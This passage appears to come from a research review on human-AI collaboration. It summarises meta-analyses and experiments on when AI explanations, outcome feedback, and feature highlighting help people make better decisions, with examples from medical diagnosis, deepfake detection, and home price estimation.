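*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later and larger synthesis by the same researchers, covers only generative AI. They used AI agents to find the experiments and extract the results, which gave 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

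This time, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as exploratory, because they tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may differ in other ways. Explanations could also produce this pattern by persuading people to follow the AI more often. In decision tasks, the AI was more accurate than people on average, so following it more often would improve their results even if they learned nothing about the task. The researchers do not report a similar link between explanations and doing better than both people alone and AI alone.

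Feedback may affect whether explanations help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers from the first meta-analysis. When participants received both explanations and feedback on outcomes, they tended to do better than either people or AI alone. When they received explanations without feedback, they tended to do worse than the better of the two. This may be because feedback lets people learn when the AI is reliable.

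This is also a comparison between different experiments, and Bansal and colleagues' results suggest some caution. Their participants received feedback after every review and did better than both the AI and unaided people, but those without explanations did as well as those with them. People given both explanations and feedback can therefore do well even if the explanations contribute nothing.

### Whether people must be able to check the advice

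Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the AI's advice. For example, an AI that answers a question about a contract might point to the relevant clause, which the reader can check in seconds. But when a classifier judges whether a hotel review is fake, highlighting the words that influenced it does not let the reader check whether it is right.

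Guo and colleagues disagree, arguing that an explanation can also help people make better use of information they already have, even if it does not show whether a particular recommendation is right. Their example is a summary of the model's accuracy, which is the same for every case but can help people decide when to rely more on their own knowledge.

The medical test shows how this could work. Suppose a doctor sees both the score and a scan that is right 80 per cent of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the score. A model predicts illness when the score is high and is also right 80 per cent of the time. The doctor knows how accurate both are but doesn't know that scores of 1 and 2 are much weaker evidence than scores of 0 and 3. When the scan and the model disagree, the doctor can only guess, so the doctor's overall accuracy remains 80 per cent.

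Now suppose an explanation shows the doctor which scores are borderline. The doctor can follow the scan when the score is 1 or 2 and the model when it is 0 or 3, which raises accuracy to 87.5 per cent, higher than either the scan or the model achieves alone. The explanation helps even though it does not verify any diagnosis and would give an ideal reader no new information.

Lai and Tan's experiment provides some evidence for this position. Telling participants that the classifier was about 87 per cent accurate raised their accuracy from 61.9 to 74.6 per cent, although the statement could not help them check any individual prediction. They were still less accurate than the classifier. Fok and Weld mainly asked whether explanations help people and AI do better together than either does alone, so this result does not refute them. A better test would use a task where people and the AI each have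 useful evidence that the other lacks, and compare explanations that people can check with ones they cannot.

### Information that people lack or leave unused

AI can help people more when its predictions contain information that their own decisions do not. Suppose a doctor already makes ideal use of a test score. A model based only on that score adds nothing, but an equally accurate model based only on a scan lowers the error rate.

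Bansal and colleagues' experiment shows a similar difference. The AI was about 84 per cent accurate on both beer and book reviews, but it helped people more with the beer reviews. It was right about many of the beer reviews that people found hard, and it corrected fewer of their mistakes on book reviews.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measured how much an ideal reader's payoff would rise if the reader received the AI's predictions in addition to people's decisions. They then randomly assigned online participants to work with different AI models and explanations. Participants improved more with the model whose predictions added more by this measure.

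They also designed an explanation that shows how each feature of a case contributes to this additional value. People who saw it together with ordinary SHAP scores improved more than people who saw only the SHAP scores or no explanation. This is encouraging, but some of the improvement may have come from seeing more explanation in total, since the random heatmap result suggests that the mere presence of an explanation can change how people respond to a prediction.

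People may also fail to use information they can see. In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) analysed an earlier experiment in which people watched videos and estimated the chance that each was a deepfake, a video manipulated with AI. They calculated how much an ideal reader of those estimates could gain from also learning seven visible features of the videos, such as blurriness or a flickering face.

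The flickering face would have added the most to people's estimates and the least to the AI's. The AI's predictions therefore reflected this clue well, while people's estimates did not. Once people could see the AI's predictions and revise their estimates, the clue had less to add, but still much more than it had for the AI. Seeing the predictions alone did not lead people to use the clue fully. An explanation that pointed out the flicker might help more, but the experiment did not test one.

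### Readers who ask why a feature was shown

How people interpret an explanation can depend on whether they ask why it mentions one feature and not another. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study an algorithm that sees every feature of a case but can show a person only a few. They compare two kinds of reader. If the algorithm shows the set of features s, with values x_s, the readers give the label these probabilities:

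- A naive reader uses p(y|x_s), which takes the values at face value.
- A sophisticated reader uses p(y|x_s, S = s), which also takes into account that the algorithm chose to show s.

Under Puli and colleagues' definition, the choice of features encodes information about the label exactly when these probabilities differ. In the earlier example with three random bits, a sophisticated reader could identify the label every time, while a naive reader could only guess.

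Guo and Spiess show that the best choice of features for sophisticated readers can perform arbitrarily badly for naive ones. Sophisticated readers, in turn, might do much better with a different design than with one made for naive readers. However, they never do worse than naive readers with the same design, so a design that works for naive readers is safer when nobody knows how people will interpret it. The best design for naive readers is also easier to find. If the number of features the algorithm may show is fixed, a computer can find it in a reasonable time, whereas the problem for sophisticated readers is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

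Real people may not behave like either the naive or the sophisticated reader. Lai and Tan's participants could see the whole review, so random highlights should not have changed either reader's decisions, but they did change the participants' decisions.

Guo and Spiess also simulated naive readers with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. Choosing up to ten features separately for each home cut the average loss by more than half compared with always showing the same features. It also worked better than showing all 43 features other than the price.

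An ideal reader could not do better with ten features than with all 43 unless the choice of features conveyed additional information. In the model, the algorithm sees every feature of a home, including its price, so it can leave out facts that would make a naive reader's estimate worse. The simulated readers may also have had inaccurate beliefs about how the features relate, in which case hiding some features could correct their mistakes. If the improvement depends on knowing the price, it would disappear for a home whose price nobody knows yet.
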